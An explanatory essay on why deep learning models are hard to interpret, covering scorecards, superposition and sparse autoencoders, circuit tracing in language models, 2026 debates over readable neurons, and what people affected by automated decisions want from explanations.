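# Why deep learning models are hard to explain to the public, and whether interpretability costs accuracy

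## What is a black-box model, and what counts as explaining it?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. Today's chatbots, image recognition and machine translation all use it. These programs produce their outputs through very large numbers of small calculations that depend on one another, so their builders struggle to tell why a program produced a given output, and so do the people whose loans or diagnoses depend on it. Such a program is usually called a black box. Many people also believe that a program people can understand must make more mistakes than a black box. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "understand" means, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

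### From a scorecard to a neural network

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns inputs into an output, such as a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Each input, like age or blood pressure, is a variable. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it uses those variables. During training, a computer runs the model on past cases with known outcomes, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. Accuracy is how often the model is right. It is measured on new cases because a model can do well on old ones just by memorising them.

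Some models are small enough to print on a card. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give this one for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

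A total above 1 means the patient should have a diagnostic test. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she should be tested. Without the high blood pressure, she would score 0 and would not be tested. A reader can also see from the card that any single row is enough to send a man for testing, while a woman needs at least eight points from the other rows to outweigh the −6.

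Cards like this look like rules of thumb, but a computer can derive them from data. It searches over small whole-number points, typically from −10 to 10, for the card that minimises

(average error on the training cases) + C × (number of lines on the card),

where C sets how much extra error the designer will accept in return for dropping a line. Hospitals have a real example in 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients from brain-wave recordings. According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, a machine-learning method produced it from 5,427 monitoring cases. It has six items worth one or two points each, and the total converts to a risk: 5% for a score of 0, 50% for 3, above 95% for 6 or 7. Doctors are still studying it: Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs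 in Medical Intensive Care Units*, evaluated the score on 670 recordings from intensive care.

A neural network starts from nearly the same arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more parameter, the bias. With three inputs the formula is

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

which has four parameters. Now put four such neurons side by side, each taking the same three inputs, and pass their four results to a final neuron. As Google's *Neural networks*, a page of its machine-learning course, works out, the count rises to 21: four parameters for each of the four neurons, and five for the last one.

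So far the extra layer adds nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and multiplying everything out would give four parameters again. A simple non-linear step after each sum changes this. The most popular one, according to the University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)*, is the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if two yes-or-no variables are coded 1 and 0, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. The effect of x₁ now depends on the value of x₂, which statisticians call an interaction, and no plain sum with one term per variable can reproduce it.

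A deep network stacks many layers of such neurons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first layers of an image model may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without a programmer specifying them. The report describes the inner workings of current models as "poorly understood".

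### Too complicated, or secret

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if a company owns it and keeps it secret. Deep networks tend to be black boxes because they are complicated. Rudin's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts across the United States use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret, but Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

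The distinction matters because publishing a model ends its secrecy but does little to make it understandable. Some AI developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anybody can download, but someone who has them all is still far from knowing why the model gave a particular answer. Publication does help somewhat, because outsiders learn which variables go in and what form the model has, and they can run experiments on it. With a secret model, they may not even be able to submit a test case. A model can also be both secret and too complicated to understand. Rudin points out that sellers have a reason to make secret models complicated, since competitors could easily reverse-engineer a formula with only a few terms.

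### An interpretable model, or an explanation afterwards

If the trouble is complexity, one response is to use an interpretable model, such as the sleep apnea card, whose form the builders have restricted so that people can follow its calculation. The right restriction depends on the subject. For patient records, it usually includes using few variables. For photographs, a model that used only five pixels would be no easier to understand, and Rudin and her colleagues prefer networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the comparison.

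The other response is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several kinds. A second model can write a sentence justifying the output. A saliency map can highlight the pixels that would most change the output if they were altered. Software can list the past cases that the network treats as most similar to the current one, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to a given case.

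Rudin and colleagues compare models and their explanations to estate agents pricing a house. One agent names a price and gives no reason. Another says that the price comes from the roof and the backyard. A third brings out comparable houses and shows how their roofs and yards lead to the figure. A saliency map is like the second agent, because it shows which parts of the input the model used but not how it used them. The comparison fits some other post-hoc methods less well, since they estimate how much each variable contributed. But every post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can differ from what the model computes. How closely the two match is called fidelity. An interpretable model, like the third agent, avoids this problem because its calculation is also its explanation. This is one of Rudin's reasons for arguing that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models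 wherever possible.

Lipton observes that humans offer only post-hoc explanations. People explain their decisions in words, and the process that produces the words may be distinct from the one that made the decision. He thinks such explanations can still be useful but warns that they can mislead. He gives the example of admissions officers who cited "leadership" for choices that were really based on race.

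Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one decision. Rudin gives the example of a model that denies a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or meets any of hundreds of other such conditions. Nobody could take in the whole list, but an applicant who meets one condition needs to see only that one, and it is a complete and true reason for the refusal. Local explanations of neural networks are rarely this simple. A saliency map applies only to one exact image, and Lipton notes that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

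Whether people need a global or a local explanation depends on their purpose. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that global understanding matters more for scientific discovery or detecting bias, and local understanding matters more when someone needs a justification for a specific decision.

### Understanding the whole, the parts or the training

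Even "being able to follow the model's own calculation" is ambiguous. Lipton splits it into three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The sleep apnea card easily meets this standard. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning on its own, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning, whose training methods worked well for reasons no one fully understood.

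These distinctions undermine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. If the sleep apnea card had 5,000 lines, it would still be a linear model and each line would still make sense, but it would lose simulatability, because no doctor could add it up at the bedside or see which combinations of conditions change the result. Lipton says the same of unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees, and holds that a compact neural network could be more transparent than any of them. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but the limits of human attention keep that disagreement small. The choice of numbers also matters. Rudin and colleagues remark that points of 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 are easy to reason with, and that 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8 would be much harder, even though the card would be the same length.

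Even in a decomposable model, the weight on a variable is not a reliable measure of how much that variable matters, because it can change when the modeller adds or removes other variables. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Linear models also often match the accuracy of deep networks only when experts first transform the raw data into elaborate new variables, which have no obvious meaning to anyone else. The linear model's training is then still easier to understand than the deep network's, but its inputs are harder to understand.

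Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three properties and describes interpretability as "an ill-defined concept".

### Measuring interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim start by defining interpretability broadly, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition covers both scorecards and post-hoc explanations, and whether a model qualifies depends on whether some person understands it.

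They complain that researchers rarely checked. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few variables, and then competed to build the best model in that class. In their view, both groups relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They think this has some value, since people are the right judges and the models do look reasonable. But people cannot determine by intuition whether all rule lists are equally understandable, how to compare a model that uses few variables with one that uses few stored examples, or whether a doctor and a loan applicant need the same thing.

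So they propose three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task. To test explanations from a diagnostic system, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with them and count, say, how many errors the doctors catch. The comparison should include explanations that human experts wrote. This is the most convincing evidence and the most expensive.
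- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives people, often without special training, a simplified task. A participant might see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Another task is to say what would have to change for the output to change.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree, and try to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding.

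They also propose a unit for such experiments, the cognitive chunk, which is a basic piece of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw variable, a whole example, or a concept that groups many details, as "neurological disorder" groups many diseases. Experts think in different chunks from lay people, so an explanation that is short for a neurologist may be long for the patient. How many chunks an explanation has and how they combine should therefore matter at least as much as its length on the page.

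Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested this in a human-grounded study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They recruited 900 people online and asked them about sets of if-then rules that supposedly recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Introducing new concepts into the rules slowed people down by around 20 seconds. Longer rules added around 10 seconds, and repeated variables added a few at most. People answered faster when a recurring concept was left inside longer lines than when it had its own name and line, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

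That last result is a good argument for running the experiment, since sensible people had guessed wrong. It is less clear how far the result applies to the general public. The team analysed only 367 of the 900 participants, mostly because it dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, so the timings describe people who could already handle such rules. The changes in the rules also had no clear effect on how often participants were right, perhaps because they were instructed to put accuracy before speed.

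Such experiments are still rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that tested their explanations on people. They searched for words in titles and abstracts, so they must have missed some, but even if they undercounted tenfold, the share would be 7%. Many of the tests they found were weak, and some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the system was explainable.

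Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to measure interpretability, and why people need it when a problem's formal statement leaves something out. They report no experiment comparing the accuracy of interpretable and opaque models, so their paper is no evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy. But it does make such a loss harder to establish. A researcher who plots accuracy against the number of branches in a decision tree has measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping trees small. To attribute that loss to interpretability, the researcher would also have to show that people understand the smaller trees better.

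## Why are deep networks hard to understand when every number in them is known?

Researchers give two main reasons why a person can know every parameter of a deep network and still not understand it. The effect of each variable may depend on a great many others, and the neurons may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

### Many variables acting on one another

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) make the usual argument about variables in the opening pages of *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that a linear model that predicts a health outcome from a few variables, such as age, weight and gender, is easy to explain in simple language, but a deep learning system might use "high-dimensional interactions among hundreds of variables" that human minds cannot grasp. They state this as background and do not test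 it.

One hundred variables can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ subsets of all sizes (2¹⁰⁰, because each variable is either in a subset or out of it). An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need about two working weeks. The triples would take more than a year, and nobody could finish all the subsets.

Subsets matter because each one can have its own term in the model. Any function of three variables is a sum of eight terms:

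f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Here c is a constant, f₁ is the part of the output that depends on x₁ alone, f₁₂ is what x₁ and x₂ contribute together beyond their separate effects, and f₁₂₃ is the part that depends on all three variables together. With 100 variables, the same expansion has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

A linear model keeps only the constant and the single-variable terms, each a straight line such as w₁x₁, and leaves out every interaction. A generalized additive model (GAM) lets each single-variable term be a curve, so a patient's risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Some GAMs also include a few pairwise terms, but they leave out the other pairs and all larger interactions. A deep network has no such restriction, so any of the terms can affect its output.

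### A network small enough to work by hand

Interactions cause trouble even in a tiny network. This one has two variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and two neurons feeding an output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1. If the four inputs are equally common, the average effect of x₁ is zero, even though changing x₁ always changes the output.

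On these inputs the network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The last term is an interaction, which a linear model cannot represent. The linear model with the smallest squared error predicts ½ for every input, an error of ½ each time. A GAM without pairwise terms does no better, because each input has only two possible values, and a curve through two points is no more flexible than a line. A GAM with one pairwise term reproduces the network's outputs exactly.

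Even the split into terms is partly a matter of convention. The formula above measures each variable's effect from a starting point where the other variable is 0, which gives x₁ a term of its own. An analyst who measures departures from the average output instead gets a constant of ½, no term for x₁ or x₂ alone, and an interaction term that accounts for all the variation in the output. Both versions produce the same four outputs, so nobody can tell from the data which is right.

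Still, this network can be understood, because it simply outputs 1 when exactly one of the variables is 1. A reader who is told this doesn't need to keep track of the nine parameters.

### What the counting does not prove

The tiny network shows a weakness in the argument from counting. A function of 100 variables, each 0 or 1, can give 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the analyst measures from the average, the only term besides the constant involves all 100 variables. That is the largest interaction possible, yet one sentence describes the function completely. A model is hard to understand when it has no short description in terms people know, and counting subsets cannot establish that it has none.

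The count also includes every possible term, even those that are zero. A linear model with 100 variables has the same 2¹⁰⁰ possible terms, and all but 101 of them are zero. Training may also leave most of a network's interactions close to zero if they do not help it predict. A network also cannot set each term independently. One with 100 inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons and one output has 10,201 parameters, which determine all of the roughly 10³⁰ terms. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular trained network relies on many interactions.

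A network that recognizes cats in photographs has to combine pixels, because the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a picture contains a cat, and even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 of them. In patient records, age and blood pressure are each informative alone, so the single-variable terms could plausibly account for most of the prediction. The sentence from Nussberger and her colleagues is about health outcomes, where the argument is weaker than it would be for images.

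### Neurons that stand for several things

Training optimises a network only for good outputs, and nothing in the procedure requires each concept to have its own neuron. If a network built its answer out of recognisable concepts, interactions between pixels would matter much less, because a person could ignore the pixels and follow the steps from whiskers and pointed ears to "cat".

Researchers who looked at single neurons often found that one neuron responded to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples in its 2023 post *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. In a small language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image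 model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A single concept can also be spread across several neurons, which is called a distributed representation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this represents no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. However, the signals can become ambiguous when concepts occur together. If a picture shows a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, and you can't tell from them whether there is also bread.

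Superposition, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, is a more careful version of this idea. The activity of n neurons is a list of n numbers, which defines a direction in n-dimensional space. If the network gives each concept its own direction, all at right angles to one another, it can read any concept without interference from the others, but it has room for only n concepts. Far more fit if the directions are only close to right angles. Each concept then interferes slightly with the others, which does little harm as long as only a few are present at a time. For example, most text about Korean grammar contains no web requests, so those two concepts would rarely interfere. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers built toy networks in which they could follow this process from start to finish, according to the index of the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

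A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own, but the directions that represent the concepts do not line up with individual neurons. With two neurons and two concepts, for example, one concept might raise the activation of both neurons while the other raises the first and lowers the second, so both neurons respond to both concepts.

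If superposition is the cause, researchers can try to undo it. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activity. It converts the activity into a much longer list of numbers and then back. Training penalises inaccurate recovery of the original and the use of many non-zero entries, so the autoencoder learns to describe each moment of the computation with only a few entries. Researchers then read the texts that make an entry non-zero and try to name it. Where they succeed, the entry is an internal feature, a concept that the network represents. Anthropic did this for a model with a single layer in 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024.

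Anthropic reports that when researchers artificially activate one of these internal features, the model's behaviour changes in predictable ways, which is decent evidence that some of the features are real. But the researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one gives a more detailed picture, so the method does not produce one correct list of a network's concepts.

Interpretability methods can also suggest meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders and other popular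 methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence by itself. Researchers also need to change whatever they have labelled and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Anthropic combined internal features with tests of this kind in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

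Models of this type have attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process the information at each word. The researchers first trained a replacement for the ordinary neurons. For Haiku, it had up to 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or word fragment). The replacement is imperfect, and in a smaller test model the best version chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they studied, they added correction terms that made the replacement match the original exactly, and they copied the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

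Next, software drew a graph of the active features, with arrows for how much each one contributed to the others. Even a short prompt could produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removed nine-tenths of the features and reduced the behaviour explained by about a fifth, but the pruned graph often still had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. A person then examined this graph, grouped features with related meanings and drew a simple diagram. Finally, the researchers suppressed or boosted a group of features in the original model and checked the result against the diagram.

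Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, but in the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the step through Texas was real, because they intervened on Haiku itself and not on the replacement.

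Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand each circuit, on prompts of only tens of words. People routinely give such models prompts thousands of words long.

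The graph also could not represent how a word affects attention, which determines which words the model draws on. This was a major limitation. One prompt gave the name of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completed it with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered by affecting attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to include attention. The replacement model may also reach an answer through different steps from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

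### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders and replacement models are both based on the assumption that a network's own neurons are the wrong units to study. That was a reasonable view in 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues compared their internal features with raw neurons and found the neurons substantially worse on every measure. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

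Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how few neurons control whether an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, follows "the parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked the neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and replaced the activity of each of the others with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and replacing only those 200 with their averages almost removed it. This set is as small as those found with sparse autoencoders. They argue that earlier comparisons went wrong by measuring a layer's output after the network had mixed its neurons together. Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

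They add that studying neurons directly does not require a second network to approximate their activity. A sparse autoencoder, which is such a network, always leaves some activity unexplained, and its dictionary can split one concept into several entries or let a narrow entry take over some of the cases that belong to a broader one. But subject-verb agreement is a simple, well-studied piece of grammar, and a small circuit for it does not imply small circuits for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis.

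Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much bolder claim in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata helped to establish the older view through his work on the image circuit that first illustrated superposition. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread that circuit, and that its neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both (MIT Technology Review interview, summarised by *Media Monitor*, 2026).

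On this account, most neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things started with one concept and spread to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Its final triggers look arbitrary unless you know the order in which it acquired them.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight one gives to weak activity, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), for example, describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by what it adds to the output.

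Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, judge neurons by what they contribute. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training, but using them to detect harmful text usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

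Goodfire published more evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe what makes each neuron fire, then had a model predict the neuron's activity from the description alone. The model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time, but this test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with a neuron for, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and put the predicted activity in its place. When the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The team still found some polysemantic neurons. Their use of agents also suggests that the hours of human work per circuit in 2025 are no longer a good guide to the effort required.

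The same team silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations and found that the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss may hide a lot of damage, so this result doesn't show that a reader could ignore most of the network. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* uses a thought experiment to suggest that destroying 95% of the circuits in a strong model might barely change its output, because the rest would still handle the most common predictions. If so, the activations that Goodfire silenced could include much of what makes the model good at difficult and unusual tasks.

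Outside researchers then tested how the result changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open-weight models needed when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share, as Goodfire's result would suggest. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

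Other researchers doubt the larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is hard to assess without knowing what it is a percentage of. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the conclusion. Nobody outside the leading companies can test whether Goodfire's methods work on commercial models with unpublished designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that no one knows whether they do, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

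### Readable parts and the whole

Cammarata and the critics could both be right, because a network may consist of readable neurons and still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. In Lipton's terms, if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, a deep network is much more decomposable than researchers believed, but it is still not simulatable because, like the sleep apnea card with 5,000 lines, it is far too long for a person to work through.

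Suppose each of Gemma's 286,000 neurons had a perfect label and a reader could take in one label per second. Reading the labels for a single token would take more than three days. The reader would then know what each neuron responds to but not how the neurons affect one another, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. The reader would still face the problem of interactions, now between concepts instead of variables.

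The caution about counting also applies to these pairs, since most of them probably have little effect on any given output. Narrow questions can have short answers. About 200 neurons account for the choice between "is" and "are", and an intermediate step, Texas, explains much of how Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. Researchers have found such answers for a modest number of behaviours, one at a time, but have not shown that these combine into a short explanation of everything a model does.

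## Why is a network's decision hard to explain to the person it affects?

The researchers who traced the steps Haiku took from "Dallas" to "Austin" had years of training, access to the model and hours to spend on one prompt. Someone who has been refused a bank loan usually has none of these. They also want to know why they were refused, not how language models store geography.

### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and scale

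Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity in the systems that filter spam, flag credit card fraud or decide who qualifies for a loan. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code or a table of weights. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works, because a calculation that adjusts thousands of numbers together does not follow the kind of steps people reason in.

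Secrecy and scale correspond roughly to Rudin's two meanings of "black box". Explaining a decision to a member of the public adds the problem of illiteracy, which applies to simple models too. For example, an applicant may not understand a weighted sum that is transparent to a statistician.

Disclosure removes secrecy, but open-weight models show that it doesn't remove the other two obstacles, technical illiteracy and scale. Teaching can reduce illiteracy, though few people will study statistics to find out why they were refused a car loan. They can also rely on experts, as they do with lawyers and accountants. Neither teaching nor disclosure helps with scale. Even an applicant who learned as much as the engineers who built the network couldn't follow its decision, because the engineers can't either. Following it would take better research tools or a different kind of model.

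It can be hard to know which kind of opacity one is facing. When a bank tells an applicant that its model is too complicated to explain, that may be true, but the bank may also have a simple model that it prefers to keep secret, or one that nobody has tried to put into plain words.

### What people want from an explanation

People rarely want a complete account of a decision, which would list everything that contributed to it. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of the social sciences by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that a good explanation is contrastive, selected and social, and depends above all on its context.

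Explanations are contrastive, meaning that they answer a question with an implied comparison. If "Why did the bank refuse me?" implies "when it approved me last year", the answer is whatever has changed since then. If it implies "when it approved my brother", the answer is whatever differs between the two of them. Explanations are also selected, meaning that people want one or two causes out of the many that contributed. The refusal also depended on where the bank set its pass mark, but an applicant who asks for the reason probably wants to hear about the missed payments. Finally, explanations are social because one person gives them to another and can adjust them to what the other already knows.

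An explanation of a network's decision can leave out nearly everything in the network and still satisfy the listener, which makes explaining it easier in one way. But somebody has to choose what to include. When a bank uses a network to assess applicants, the bank usually makes that choice, and it may prefer some reasons to others. An applicant who cannot inspect the model has to trust that choice.

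Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI to find out what people ask when they can ask anything. Half considered a system that a company had developed for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The others considered a wristband that raises the alarm when an elderly wearer falls. Each person had half an hour to question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system. For the second 15 minutes, they also had a list of sample questions from AI practitioners.

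Participants asked 388 questions. Nearly half, 187, were about how the system worked, but many of these came only after people had seen the list. Without prompting, those who considered the employment system asked which variables it used and why. They also asked questions that explaining the model's calculation wouldn't answer, such as why the agency wanted the system, whether a job-seeker could appeal, and whether a conversation with the counsellor would still count. Questions about the wristband were more practical. For example, one care worker wanted to know whether you could shower with it. Only six of the 388 questions were about how a system would handle a particular case. People who had just received a refusal would surely ask this more often than these participants, who were voting on a policy.

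The employment system used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, so people's trouble understanding it did not come from the scale of a deep network. Before hearing any explanation, only four of the 24 said they did not understand their system well. Afterwards, four rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That person had arguably learned something, so a lower rating does not necessarily mean the explanation failed, and a high rating is poor evidence that it worked. Some people wanted someone else to judge the system for them, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?"

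Explanations could also change people's minds about whether a system was fair. One counsellor asked what the variable "regional labor market" meant. The researcher answered that it was meant to show how many jobs were available, but also stood in for where a person lived. This plain description, without any mathematics, was enough for the counsellor to call the variable discriminatory.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, surveyed two groups of 200 people about bail decisions and found that participants wanted both human and AI decision-makers to justify themselves. But people may want more than a reason. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using hypothetical cases that included credit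 scoring. Participants thought of AI as applying rigid criteria, and they valued what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. An applicant who missed two payments while in hospital, for example, already knows why their score is low. They want someone to listen to their circumstances and have the power to act on them, which a better explanation of the score would not give them.

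### A refused loan

With a scorecard, a short and contrastive explanation is easy to give. Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 700 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment, adds 5 for each year in the current job, and lends to anyone who reaches 660. An applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job scores

700 − (2 × 40) + (3 × 5) = 635,

so the bank refuses. With one missed payment fewer, the score would have been 675 and the bank would have lent the money. The applicant can check this on paper. They can also work out that the missing 25 points are worth five more years in the job.

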